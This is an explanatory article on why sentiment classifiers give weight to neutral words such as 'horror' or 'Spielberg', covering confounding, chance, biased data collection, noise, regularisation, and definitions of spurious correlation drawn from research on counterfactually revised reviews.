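# Spurious Word Correlations in Sentiment Classifiers and How Revised Reviews Remove Them

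## What does it mean for a neutral word to carry weight in a sentiment classifier?

Sentiment classification means labelling a text by the opinion it expresses about something, such as a film, a restaurant or a political candidate. The simplest version has two labels, positive and negative. Researchers have used film reviews as test material for more than twenty years, largely because the reviewers' star ratings can serve as labels.

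A large language model can label a text, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025) still describe supervised learning as the most common method in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. In supervised learning, an algorithm uses texts that already have labels (the training data) to set the numbers inside the classifier so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. For the simple classifiers below, the algorithm receives only the words and the labels, with nothing to indicate that "wonderful" is praise and "horror" is a genre. "Horror" is a neutral word, meaning that by itself it expresses no opinion of the thing reviewed. But if reviews containing "horror" are negative more often than other reviews, the word helps to predict the label, and the algorithm will use it.

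### From a review to a score

A classifier takes numbers as input, so a review must first be converted into numbers. The simplest way is the bag of words, which records which words a text contains and how often, but not their order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, reduce a short, enthusiastic film review to word counts: "it" six times, "I" five times, "the" four times, "love" and "recommend" once each, and so on. Many systems then apply TF-IDF. *A tutorial on information retrieval* defines it as a word's count in a text multiplied by a number that is larger when fewer texts contain the word. As a result, "the" gets a low value and a rare surname gets a high one.

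A bag-of-words representation discards word order, so "I love this movie" and "This is a love story" each contribute one "love," though only the first is praise.

A linear classifier holds one number for every word in its vocabulary, the word's weight. To score a review it multiplies each word's value $x_i$ by that word's weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$ (the bias) that belongs to no word:

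$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The classifier labels a review positive if its score is above zero and negative if it is below zero. The sign of a word's weight therefore determines which label the word favours, and the size determines how far each occurrence moves the score. A word with a weight of zero does not affect the decision. A neutral word carries weight if the classifier gives it a weight some distance from zero, so that its presence moves the score toward one label.

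Take the review "a horror film with a great script". The weights below are invented, and the bias is zero.

| Word | Times in the review | Weight (invented) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| horror | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| with | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| script | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Sum** | | | **−0.5** |

The classifier labels the review negative because "horror" and "script" together outweigh "great", the only word in it that expresses an opinion, even though the reviewer is praising the script. Replacing "horror" with "crime", which has a weight of zero, raises the score to +1.0 and flips the label to positive, although the reviewer's opinion is the same in both versions.

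Neutral features can also push a review's score toward the correct label, which is part of why they are hard to notice. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 chapter scores a favourable review using six features and weights that they, too, assume. The total is 0.833, which logistic regression correctly converts into a probability above one half, 0.70, that the review is positive. But the opinion words, the word "no" and the bias sum to −3.6. The number of first- and second-person pronouns (+1.5) and the length of the text (+2.9) lift the score above zero, and neither is an opinion of the film.

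### How three algorithms set the weights

Three linear classifiers recur in this literature, and each gets its weights differently.

Naive Bayes counts. For each label it estimates how probable a word is in texts with that label, by dividing the word's occurrences by all the words in those texts. The classifier adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for each label, along with the logarithm of how common the label is, and picks the label with the higher total. The difference between the two totals is a linear score, in which a word's weight is

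$$w = \ln P(\text{word} \mid \text{positive}) - \ln P(\text{word} \mid \text{negative})$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy training set of three negative and two positive reviews, adding one to every count so that no probability is zero. "Fun" occurs once in the positive reviews and never in the negative ones, so its probabilities are 2/29 and 1/34 and its weight is about +0.85. "Summer" gets the same weight because it also occurs once, in the same review ("the most fun film of the summer"). "The" occurs twice in that review and never in the negative ones, so its weight is about +1.26. With more text, the counts for "the" would even out, but the formula would still compute the weights of "fun" and "summer" in the same way.

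Logistic regression starts with all weights at zero. For each review, it turns the score $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$, compares that with the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and moves each weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error. The step for a word is proportional to the error times the word's value in that review. Jurafsky and Martin work through one such step on a positive review with three positive words and two negative words. With all weights at zero, the probability is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. After the step, the weight is 0.15 for positive words and 0.10 for negative words. The negative words get a positive weight because they appeared in a positive review. Only later negative reviews will bring that weight below zero, and those that contain both "awful" and "script" will lower the weights of both words.

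As O'Connor (2020) explains in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, logistic regression learns all its weights jointly, so words that tend to appear together are not counted twice. If "horror" and "zombie" mostly occur in the same reviews, Naive Bayes gives each its full weight, whereas logistic regression tends to split the weight between them.

A support vector machine (SVM) treats each review as a point in a space with one axis per word, and looks for the boundary that separates positive from negative points with the widest possible gap. The weights come out as a sum over the training reviews,

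$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_j \alpha_j c_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the list of word values for review $j$, $c_j$ is +1 or −1 for its label, and $\alpha_j$ is a number, never negative, that the training procedure finds. Most of the $\alpha_j$ can be zero. The reviews with an $\alpha_j$ above zero, the support vectors, are those that pin down the boundary. A word's weight is then its total value in the positive support vectors minus its total value in the negative ones, with each review multiplied by its $\alpha_j$. What the word means does not enter into this sum either.

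### A word list from 2002

Researchers found useful but unobvious words almost as soon as they applied machine learning to sentiment. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan took 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews from an internet newsgroup and tested whether a short list of telling words could sort them. Two computer science graduate students each wrote a list from intuition. One list included "dazzling", "brilliant", "suck" and "hideous", and the other included "gripping", "badass", "cliched" and "boring". Counting the positive and negative words from each list gave the right label for 58% and 64% of the reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. The counts tied in 75% and 39% of the reviews, respectively, mostly because no listed word appeared.

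The researchers then made a third list, based partly on word counts in the reviews. Its positive half was "love", "wonderful", "best", "great", "superb", "still" and "beautiful", and its negative half was "bad", "worst", "stupid", "waste", "boring", the question mark and the exclamation mark. This list reached 69% accuracy, with ties in only 16% of reviews. That accuracy is somewhat inflated, because the counts came from the whole collection, including the reviews used for testing.

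Counting words from such a list amounts to a simple linear classifier with weights of +1 and −1. Someone listing words of praise and blame would probably not think of "still", "?" or "!". Pang and colleagues explain two of them after the fact. Question marks appear in sentences like "What was the director thinking?", and "still" appears in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing". These are decent explanations, so the two are less clear-cut cases than "horror". A question mark expresses no opinion by itself, but a reviewer may well be using it to express one.

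The blog Skeptric repeated the exercise on a corrected version of the same data in *Thumbs Up?* (2023). The third list gets 70% right, and many of its worst errors come from repeated punctuation. One positive review scores −15 because it contains nine exclamation marks and six question marks. Its listed words cancel out, with "great" and "still" appearing twice each, "bad" and "stupid" once each, and "worst" twice. Skeptric also found that positive reviews were longer on average (798 words and punctuation marks against 716), and labelling every review above 730 as positive gave 54% accuracy.

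With full vocabularies, the three algorithms did better than any list. Pang and colleagues used 16,165 words and recorded only whether each was present. Naive Bayes reached 81.0%, logistic regression (then called maximum entropy) 80.4% and the SVM 82.9%. They also tried the 2,633 adjectives alone, on the theory that adjectives carry most of the opinion, and accuracy fell to between 75% and 78%. The 2,633 most frequent words of any kind gave between 80% and 81.4%. A builder who wants accuracy therefore has little reason to restrict the vocabulary to words that look relevant. These results don't quite prove that neutral words contribute much to accuracy, since "love", "waste" and "sucks" can express opinions without being adjectives.

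### Why good accuracy does not settle the matter

High accuracy on the usual test doesn't show whether a classifier relies on words that express sentiment or on neutral words that happen to occur with one label. Researchers normally split one collection of reviews at random into training data and test data, so the links between words and labels in one part also exist in the other. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on sentences from film reviews and looked at its weights. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight. "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a stronger negative weight than "failure". Such weights mostly improve accuracy on other sentences from the same collection.

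Neutral words stop helping a classifier when their link to sentiment changes. If Spielberg makes a bad film, his name will push the scores of negative reviews toward positive. Some reviews in the original collection also go against the trend. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. A classifier that relied on that word alone would get 80 right, which is about the accuracy of the 2002 systems, but it would misclassify all 20 positive reviews. Wang and Culotta therefore measure accuracy separately on texts where the correlation misleads, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg", and on texts where it helps. The average over both can be high even when accuracy on the misleading texts is poor. These errors can matter more outside film reviews. Wang and Culotta point out that a classifier for abusive comments may flag harmless ones because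 they name an ethnic group that is often harassed.

The Spielberg case also shows where such a link can come from. When Spielberg directs a film, his name appears in the reviews, and if he directs it well, the reviews are also favourable. His directing is a confounder, a common cause that makes the word and the label correlate although neither affects the other. Adding "Spielberg" to a hostile review, for example, does not make it favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, call a correlation spurious when it is due to confounding and not to a direct or indirect causal path, though the right definition is in dispute. Their own classifiers gave large negative weights to neutral words such as "horror" and "script". An SVM they trained labelled 80% of ordinary film reviews correctly, but only 51% after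 people had rewritten the reviews to reverse their sentiment.

Besides rewriting the test reviews, researchers can break the link between a word and a label by testing on texts from a different source than the training data. Accuracy on such texts is called out-of-domain accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues measured it by training on film reviews and testing on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. "Awful" means much the same in all of these, but "script" in a software review probably means a small program, and whatever made the word a bad sign in film reviews is no reason to expect it to be one there.

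## How does a neutral word acquire a high weight?

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and SVMs all tend to give a word weight when it turns up more often with one label than with the other. A convenient measure of this is the word's positive share: of the training reviews that contain the word, the fraction that are positive. Suppose that half of all the reviews are positive, that positive and negative reviews are about equally long, and that the word occurs once in each review that has it. Its Naive Bayes weight is then about

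$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the positive share. A share of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, 0.64 gives +0.58 and 0.36 gives −0.58. Logistic regression and SVMs fit all the weights together, so their weights don't follow this formula exactly, but a lopsided share is usually where the trouble starts.

A neutral word can appear disproportionately in positive or negative reviews because of a common cause, chance or the way someone collected the reviews. It can also gain extra weight because the classifier handles the real opinion words badly. The distinction matters partly because more training data helps with only some of these problems.

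### A common cause

"Horror" probably has a negative weight because of the films it describes. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a theoretical follow-up to the film-review experiment, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) mention the link between genre and production quality as an example of a background relationship that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

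Some invented numbers show how such a link produces a weight. Suppose that 60% of the reviews containing "horror" are about cheaply made films, compared with 20% of other reviews. Suppose also that 80% of reviews of cheap films are negative, whatever the genre, compared with 40% for better-funded films. The negative share for "horror" is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

and for the other reviews it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. "Horror" ends up with a weight of about −0.6. Yet among cheap films alone, horror and non-horror reviews are equally likely to be negative, and the same holds among better-funded ones. A classifier that had the budget as an input could do without "horror" entirely. A bag of words doesn't include the budget, so "horror" serves as a rough stand-in for it. Ten times as many reviews from the same site would leave the share at 0.64.

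In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on 10,000 sentences, half of them positive, from reviews of Amazon Kindle books. The word "free" got a weight of −1.41, making it one of only 194 words whose weight exceeded 1.0 in either direction, their threshold for a strong correlation with a label. One of the sentences that contributed to this weight is "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", where only "boring" is negative. The classifier then misclassified some positive reviews that mention a free book.

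Wang and Culotta attribute the weight of "free" to its high frequency in negative reviews. The book's price is a plausible cause of both the word and the negative review, because a free book attracts readers who would not have paid for it, and some of them will dislike it and mention that it was free. The word is not always neutral, though, since "at least it was free" is a put-down. Mislabelled sentences are a less likely explanation. Each sentence inherited its label from the star rating of the whole review, so the label could be wrong, but when Wang and Culotta checked 500 Kindle sentences by hand for their earlier study, 484 were labelled correctly.

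The same classifier design also learned to treat "film" and "movie" differently. In the film-review data, "film" goes with high ratings and "movie" with low ones, although the two words mean the same thing. Perhaps people who write "film" tend to choose different things to watch, or are gentler about them. The weight of "movie" was only −0.236, but that was slightly larger in size than the +0.231 for "good", and the classifier labelled "Really good movie" negative.

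Some of the other words with high weights are harder to trace to a common cause. In the original film-review experiment, Kaushik and colleagues found "has", "both" and "its" among the words weighted most strongly toward the positive label, and "own", "minutes" and "something" among those weighted most strongly toward the negative one. A reviewer's style might explain a few of these, and chance may account for part of the weight of others.

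### Chance

Suppose that a neutral word has no link to sentiment at all, so that each review containing it is as likely to be positive as negative. Its positive share in a particular training set will still rarely be exactly 0.5, for the same reason that 50 coin tosses rarely give exactly 25 heads. The standard error, which measures how far the share typically falls from its true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

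for a word found in $n$ reviews. With 50 reviews, this is 0.07. About 95% of such words will have a share within 1.96 standard errors of one half, which means between 0.36 and 0.64, and about one in twenty will fall outside. (The exact figure depends on how one treats the edges. A split of 33 to 17 or worse has a probability of 3.3%, and a split of 32 to 18 or worse has a probability of 6.5%.)

A word at the edge of that range looks just like "horror" in the invented example, where the positive share was 0.36. With 50 reviews, nobody could tell the two apart from the counts. The range depends heavily on how common the word is:

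| Reviews containing the word | Standard error | Range for 95% of neutral words | Naive Bayes weight at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 0.81 | ±1.45 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.64 | ±0.57 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.57 | ±0.28 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | ±0.18 |

The training set in the film-review experiment had 1,707 original reviews, so a word had to appear in about 3% of them to reach 50 reviews. Most words in any large vocabulary are rarer than that. Suppose that 2,000 neutral words appear in 50 reviews each and that none has a real link to sentiment. By chance, about 100 will have a share of positive reviews outside the range 0.36 to 0.64, roughly half of them toward each label. About two will have a split of 37 to 13 or worse, which gives a weight of more than 1.0. A list of the twenty heaviest words for each label will tend to include such chance results. A strange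 word near the top is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, unless it appears in enough reviews to rule out luck.

Small training sets cause a further problem for logistic regression and SVMs, which then have more weights to set than reviews to learn from. With 5,000 words and 1,707 reviews, some set of weights will usually reproduce every training label exactly, even if the labels were shuffled at random. For example, the algorithm can correctly classify a sarcastic negative review full of words like "brilliant" by lowering the weights of a few rare words in it, such as a minor actor's surname, with almost no effect on how it classifies the other reviews.

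Correlations that arise by chance shrink with more data, while those from a common cause remain. A word that appears in 50 of the present reviews would appear in about 500 of a collection ten times as large, and its weight would rarely exceed 0.18, though the larger collection would also bring in new rare words with the same problem. In test reviews from the same source, "horror" is still linked with bad reviews and helps accuracy, whereas a word whose correlation arose by chance is equally likely to appear in good and bad reviews and only adds errors.

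### Biased collection

People who build a dataset can also skew a word's share by choosing which texts to include. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models this with rejection sampling. The model starts from an ideal collection in which no single word gives any information about the label, so every word has a positive share of 0.5. Someone draws a text from this collection. If the text contains a particular word and has the negative label, the person puts it back with probability $r$ and draws again. Otherwise, the text goes into the dataset.

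Say the word is "Spielberg", and the person building the dataset passes over half of the hostile reviews that name him, because they seem untypical. Out of 100 drawn reviews that contain the name, 50 are positive and all of them stay. Of the 50 negative ones, 25 stay. The positive share in the finished dataset is 50/75, or 0.67. In general, it is

$$p = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

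which is 0.5 when $r$ is zero and rises to 1 when the person rejects every negative example. The odds of a positive label become $1/(1-r)$ to one, so the Naive Bayes weight is $-\ln(1-r)$, or 0.69 for $r$ = 0.5. Rejecting as few as a fifth of the negative examples gives a share of 0.56 and a weight of 0.22.

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the results of many human biases, not as a description of how anyone builds datasets. These biases include habits of word use in the source texts and instructions that nudge paid writers toward certain phrases. An automatic filter can have the same effect. Kaushik and colleagues, for instance, dropped the longest 20% of the IMDb reviews before sampling, to keep the editing manageable. If a word occurs mostly in long favourable reviews and short hostile ones, this kind of filter will make the remaining reviews containing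 the word more negative overall, even though it uses neither the word nor the label.

More data from the same source doesn't help, because $n$ has no effect on the expected share. It only affects the spread around it, which has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

This is the ordinary variance of a proportion. The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares the fraction in $r$, which appears to be a mistake. With no bias and 50 reviews, it would give a standard error of 0.035, half the correct value, and the paper's own significance test for single words uses the ordinary version. The argument holds with either formula. At $r$ = 0.5, a word found in 50 reviews will have a share between 0.54 and 0.80 in 95% of datasets. With 5,000 reviews, the range is 0.65 to 0.68. More reviews bring the estimate closer to 0.67, which is wrong because the share in the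 ideal collection was 0.5.

A larger dataset can look worse even when its words tilt toward one label no more strongly than before, because smaller tilts become too unlikely to dismiss as luck. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words that departed detectably from an even split when they kept only 24% of a large collection of sentence pairs.

Adding texts from a different source may help. If a second person rejects half of the *positive* reviews that name Spielberg, pooling 100 draws from each person leaves 75 positive and 75 negative reviews, and the share is back at 0.5. Gardner and colleagues expect something like this when many annotators have unrelated quirks, but not when the annotators share a bias, for example because they all read the same instructions or grew up with the same prejudices.

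The distinction between this route and a common cause depends partly on which collection one considers ideal. If cheap horror films get bad reviews, "horror" will appear disproportionately in negative reviews in a fair sample, even if no reviews were rejected. That sample is still biased relative to a collection in which no word favours either label.

### Imperfect measurement of the real signal

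An algorithm that counts each word separately gives weight to a neutral word if it appears mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews. This imbalance doesn't fully explain why logistic regression or an SVM would give the word weight, since these can take other words into account. If "dreadful", "tedious" and similar words already account for the bad reviews of horror films, "horror" adds nothing to the prediction. Kaushik and colleagues use a small linear model to work out when it does add something.

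Their model has a hidden common cause $z$, a real feature $x_1$ that determines the label, a neutral feature $x_2$ that doesn't, and the label $y$, which is a continuous number here. One can think of $z$ as production quality, $x_1$ as the amount of praise in a review, and $x_2$ as how much the review talks about romance, a genre word that had a positive weight in the film-review experiment. With every coefficient set to 1, the model is

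$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

where $z$ and the three $u$ terms are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The classifier doesn't see $x_1$ itself. It sees a blurred version, $x_1$ plus random noise with variance $s$.

Least-squares regression picks the two weights that make the average squared error in predicting $y$ as small as possible. Those weights have to satisfy two equations, whose coefficients are the variances and covariances of the features and the label:

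$$(2+s)\,w_1 + w_2 = 2$$
$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$$

The solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With no noise, the real feature gets a weight of 1 and the neutral feature gets zero, even though the neutral feature is correlated with the label, because talk of romance adds no information once the amount of praise is known exactly. When praise is measured with noise, talk of romance helps predict the label. A review that talks about romance is more likely to be about a well-made film, so the true amount of praise is more likely to be higher than the measured amount. The regression therefore shifts some weight from the noisy measure of praise to romance. At $s$ = 3, the two weights are equal. As the noise grows without limit, the real feature becomes useless and the prediction relies entirely on the neutral feature, whose weight approaches 0.5.

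The neutral feature gets this weight only if it shares a cause with the real one. In the general formula, the numerator of its weight is the product of the noise variance, the variance of $z$ and the strengths of the three causal links. If any of these is zero, so is the weight. Measurement error therefore amplifies the effect of a confounder but can't create a link by itself.

Reviews don't literally contain this kind of noise, as Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that when a neural network learns from a limited number of texts, its imperfect internal representation of the text has a similar effect. A bag of words blurs the signal more obviously, for example by counting the "good" in "not good" as praise. That may be why "good" had a weight of only 0.231 in Wang and Culotta's film classifier, small enough for "movie" to cancel it.

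A second version of the model reverses the arrow between the real feature and the label. In the first version, the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is favourable. In the second, the reviewer's sentiment comes first and produces the words. The hidden cause $z$ now affects both the sentiment and some other attribute, such as the genre, and that attribute produces the neutral word. With all the coefficients and variances again set to 1, the weights become

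$$w_1 = \frac{5}{8+3s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1+s}{8+3s}$$

so the neutral feature has a weight of 1/8 even when the noise is zero.

| Noise variance $s$ | Text determines label: real feature | Text determines label: neutral feature | Sentiment produces words: real feature | Sentiment produces words: neutral feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
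| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The neutral word gets some weight because praise is now only an effect of the sentiment. Two people who liked a film equally will praise it to different degrees, so even an exact count of the praise leaves some doubt about what they thought, and the neutral word reduces that doubt a little. This version arguably fits film reviews better when the labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. If so, neutral words should have some weight however well the classifier reads the text.

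Kaushik and colleagues describe their model as speculative, but they tested one of its predictions. They took 1,700 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that carry the sentiment, and replaced varying shares of the words in those passages with random ones. An SVM trained on the untouched reviews correctly classified 87.8% of ordinary test reviews and 51.8% of test reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. These figures fell to 84.5% and 33.5% when half of the words in the sentiment passages were replaced, and to 76.7% and 17.1% when all of them were. Guessing would give 50%, so 17.1% means that the SVM was systematically wrong. The rewritten reviews keep most of their neutral words while their label changes, so a classifier that relies on neutral words will keep giving the old label.

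Noise in the rest of the text had the opposite effect, and accuracy on the rewritten reviews rose to 74.3%. This also fits the model. If the real feature is already noisy, adding noise to the neutral one shifts weight back to the real one. With $s$ = 1, also adding noise of variance 1 to the neutral feature lowers its weight from 0.20 to 0.125.

In the original experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews instead of filling them with random words. An SVM trained on the remaining text classified only 57.8% of ordinary reviews correctly, which is above chance but far below 76.7%. The remaining text therefore does carry information about the label, but how much depends on the procedure.

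### Why exact measurement may still not be enough

The zero in the first row of the table holds for a regression trained to convergence on plenty of data, without regularization. Real classifiers usually don't meet at least one of these conditions.

In the simplest case, a neutral word has a high weight because training stopped early. In the first version of the model without noise, both weights start at zero and change in small steps that reduce the error (with a step size of 0.1). After one step, the weights are 0.2 for the real feature and 0.1 for the neutral one, because both are correlated with the label and training has not yet separated their effects. The neutral weight peaks at 0.21 after five steps, falls to 0.16 after ten, and is close to zero only after about fifty. Logistic regression is trained in similar steps. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution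 Performance* (2022), Nagarajan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a linear classifier trained for a finite time still depends partly on the spurious feature, even with a large sample.

SVMs have a different weakness. An SVM finds the widest gap between positive and negative reviews by finding the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that keep every training review at least a fixed distance on the correct side. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan and colleagues study data in which the real features alone can separate the two labels perfectly. They observe that the real features need larger weights when there are more examples to separate. A classifier can keep its weights smaller overall by also using a spurious feature for the majority of examples, where that feature indicates the correct label. The widest-gap solution therefore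 uses the spurious feature, even though it isn't needed to separate the labels.

Many classifiers also include an explicit penalty on large weights, known as ridge or L2 regularisation, which keeps them from fitting every accident in the training data. The penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is cheaper to spread a prediction over two correlated features than to load it all onto one. In the noise-free model above, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ changes the neutral weight from zero to

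$$w_2 = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(3+\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, the real feature gets 0.625 and the neutral one 0.125.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this for linear regression with many features. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the real feature with an unrelated one, as if someone had pasted a truck over the boat in a photograph of the sea, and checking whether the output still correlates with the original label. The expected reliance is zero without a penalty, but generally not with one. They also show that the penalty with the lowest error on test data from the same source lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. By analogy, the standard practice of tuning the penalty on held-out reviews from the training source would tend to select a setting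 at which the classifier uses neutral words. The analogy is loose because the theorem covers regression on normally distributed features, while a review is a list of word counts. The zero-reliance result also requires at least as many training examples as features, but here there are only 1,707 reviews for a vocabulary of several thousand words.

Dropping the penalty from a text classifier invites the overfitting described under chance, and adjusting it seems to achieve little. Wang and Culotta varied the strength of the penalty in their logistic regression by a factor of 10,000. Even a careful choice improved accuracy on texts with reversed sentiment by no more than two percentage points. They think this is because many of the spurious words are so strongly correlated with the labels that a penalty can't shrink their weights enough.

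## Which correlated words count as spurious?

A penalty on large weights treats "horror" and "awful" alike, because the algorithm uses only the counts and the labels. Suppose that "horror" and the mild criticism "uneven" each occur in 50 training reviews, 18 of them positive. Naive Bayes then gives both a weight of about −0.58, and nothing in these counts shows which word names a genre. Kaushik and colleagues point out that statistical learning in general exploits whatever predicts the label and includes no concept of a spurious predictor.

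A purely statistical definition therefore covers far too much. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) start with such a definition, calling a link spurious if a label is more or less probable among texts with some attribute than among texts in general. "Awful" meets this definition as easily as "horror" does. They narrow it by instructing a language model to propose only patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, so a judgement about relevance comes before any counting. They then edit a pattern out of some texts while keeping the meaning, and check whether a trained classifier becomes less confident in the associated label. They need this check because a classifier may not use every correlation in its training data. On sentiment data, they found no pattern that the classifier was exploiting, though they tested only patterns that the language model had proposed.

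### Would changing the word change the label?

Under the causal definition from the film-review experiment, a correlation is spurious if it comes from confounding rather than a causal path. Kaushik and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which is to imagine changing the feature and consider whether the label would still apply. "A dull horror film" is as negative as "a dull crime film", so "horror" is spurious. Changing "an awful film" to "a superb film" reverses the opinion, so "awful" is not spurious.

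Wang and Culotta use nearly the same criterion. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in labelling the sentence. Their two annotators sorted words this way and agreed on about 96% of them, disagreeing mostly about slang and abbreviations. People seem to find the distinction easy for words like "Spielberg" and "masterpiece".

Function words are harder to classify. Kaushik and colleagues list "even" among the seemingly irrelevant words with large negative weights, but it was also among the words their editors removed most often when turning negative reviews into positive ones. Removing it makes sense if the reviewer had written something like "not even the music is good", where "even" strengthens the complaint.

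The practical version also covers more than confounding. A word may appear more often in negative reviews by chance, without sharing a common cause with the label, yet changing it wouldn't change the opinion. Some correlations that arise from selection also lack a common cause and meet the practical test. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many, while most romantic comedies do, genre will predict the score in this collection even if it doesn't in the full set of films. The practical version is probably better, because it would be odd to call "horror" spurious when its weight comes from film budgets but not when it comes from the review cut-off.

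This test also has two problems. First, if the labels are the reviewers' star ratings, editing any word afterwards doesn't change the rating. Kaushik and colleagues allow for this by also counting a link as spurious if changing the label would not change the feature. If the reviewer had disliked the film, "superb" would have disappeared from the review and "horror" would have stayed. Second, replacing one "amazing" in a 200-word rave rarely changes the label, because the rest of the review is still favourable. The test works best on single sentences, which Wang and Culotta used.

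Veitch and colleagues turn the idea into a requirement on the classifier. Let $Z$ be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre, and let $X(z)$ be the review as it would have read if the genre had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all genres $z$ and $z'$. A classifier that changes its prediction when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler" fails. For a linear classifier, the weights of the genre words don't have to be zero. If changing the genre only replaces "horror" with "crime", the two words just need equal weights.

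Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data. When the opinion produces the text, an invariant classifier's scores for positive reviews must have the same distribution for horror films as for other films, and the same must hold for negative reviews. A classifier that fails this check isn't invariant, though passing doesn't prove that it is. Comparing all horror reviews with all other reviews would be misleading, since even a perfect classifier gives horror films lower scores on average if more of their reviews are negative. When the text determines the label, the appropriate comparison can be different.

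Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether the classifier should ignore genre. A classifier that ignored it would have trouble with "disturbing", for example, which is often praise in a review of a horror film and a complaint in a review of a children's film.

Researchers often care about spurious words because their links to the label may not hold elsewhere, but this instability is only part of the definition that Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. For them, a spurious correlation requires a factor that is informative about both the text and the label, and a link between that factor and the label that might not hold outside the training data. They give the example of medical records from several hospitals, where a record's formatting indicates which hospital it came from, which in turn helps predict the diagnosis. "Boring"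 might deserve a larger negative weight in book reviews than in reviews of kitchen appliances, but they don't consider it spurious, because it bears directly on the label in both.

### The case for suspecting every word

Gardner and colleagues reject the line between "horror" and "amazing". They call a task a competency problem if no single feature is informative about the label. For sentiment, this means that every word has a positive share of 0.5, as in the ideal collection from their model of biased sampling. They argue that language understanding tasks are of this kind, so any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. (They also build a statistical test on this assumption, and use it to analyse edited data.)

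Gardner and colleagues base their argument on what it takes to understand a sentence. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable reviews, but a competent reader doesn't label "it's amazing that anyone paid to see this" as positive, because the meaning depends on how the words combine. The correlation reflects how often people use the word in praise, and a classifier can exploit it without understanding any sentence. Researchers are already suspicious when "cat" or "sleeping" helps predict whether one sentence follows from another. Gardner and colleagues apply the same suspicion to sentiment, although they concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

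A four-phrase training set from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, shows how demanding this assumption is:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so Naive Bayes gives them all a weight of zero. Logistic regression does the same, because with all weights at zero, its errors are +0.5 on the positive phrases and −0.5 on the negative ones, and these cancel for each word.

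No linear classifier on a bag of words can label all four phrases correctly. The two positive phrases together contain the same words as the two negative ones, so both pairs have the same total score. A correct classifier would need that total to be above zero for the positive pair and below zero for the negative pair. Perfectly balanced data would thus remove the weight of "horror" from the classifiers in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, but also the weight of "awful".

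Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example mainly to argue that the problem is not limited to single words. A classifier could memorise that "very good" is positive and "not good" is negative, get every training phrase right, and then call "not very good" positive. If context makes single words suspect, it also makes pairs of words suspect, so one would have to balance the pairs, then the triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contain nothing to learn. They don't know whether balancing only up to some shorter length would remove the spurious correlations and still leave enough signal.

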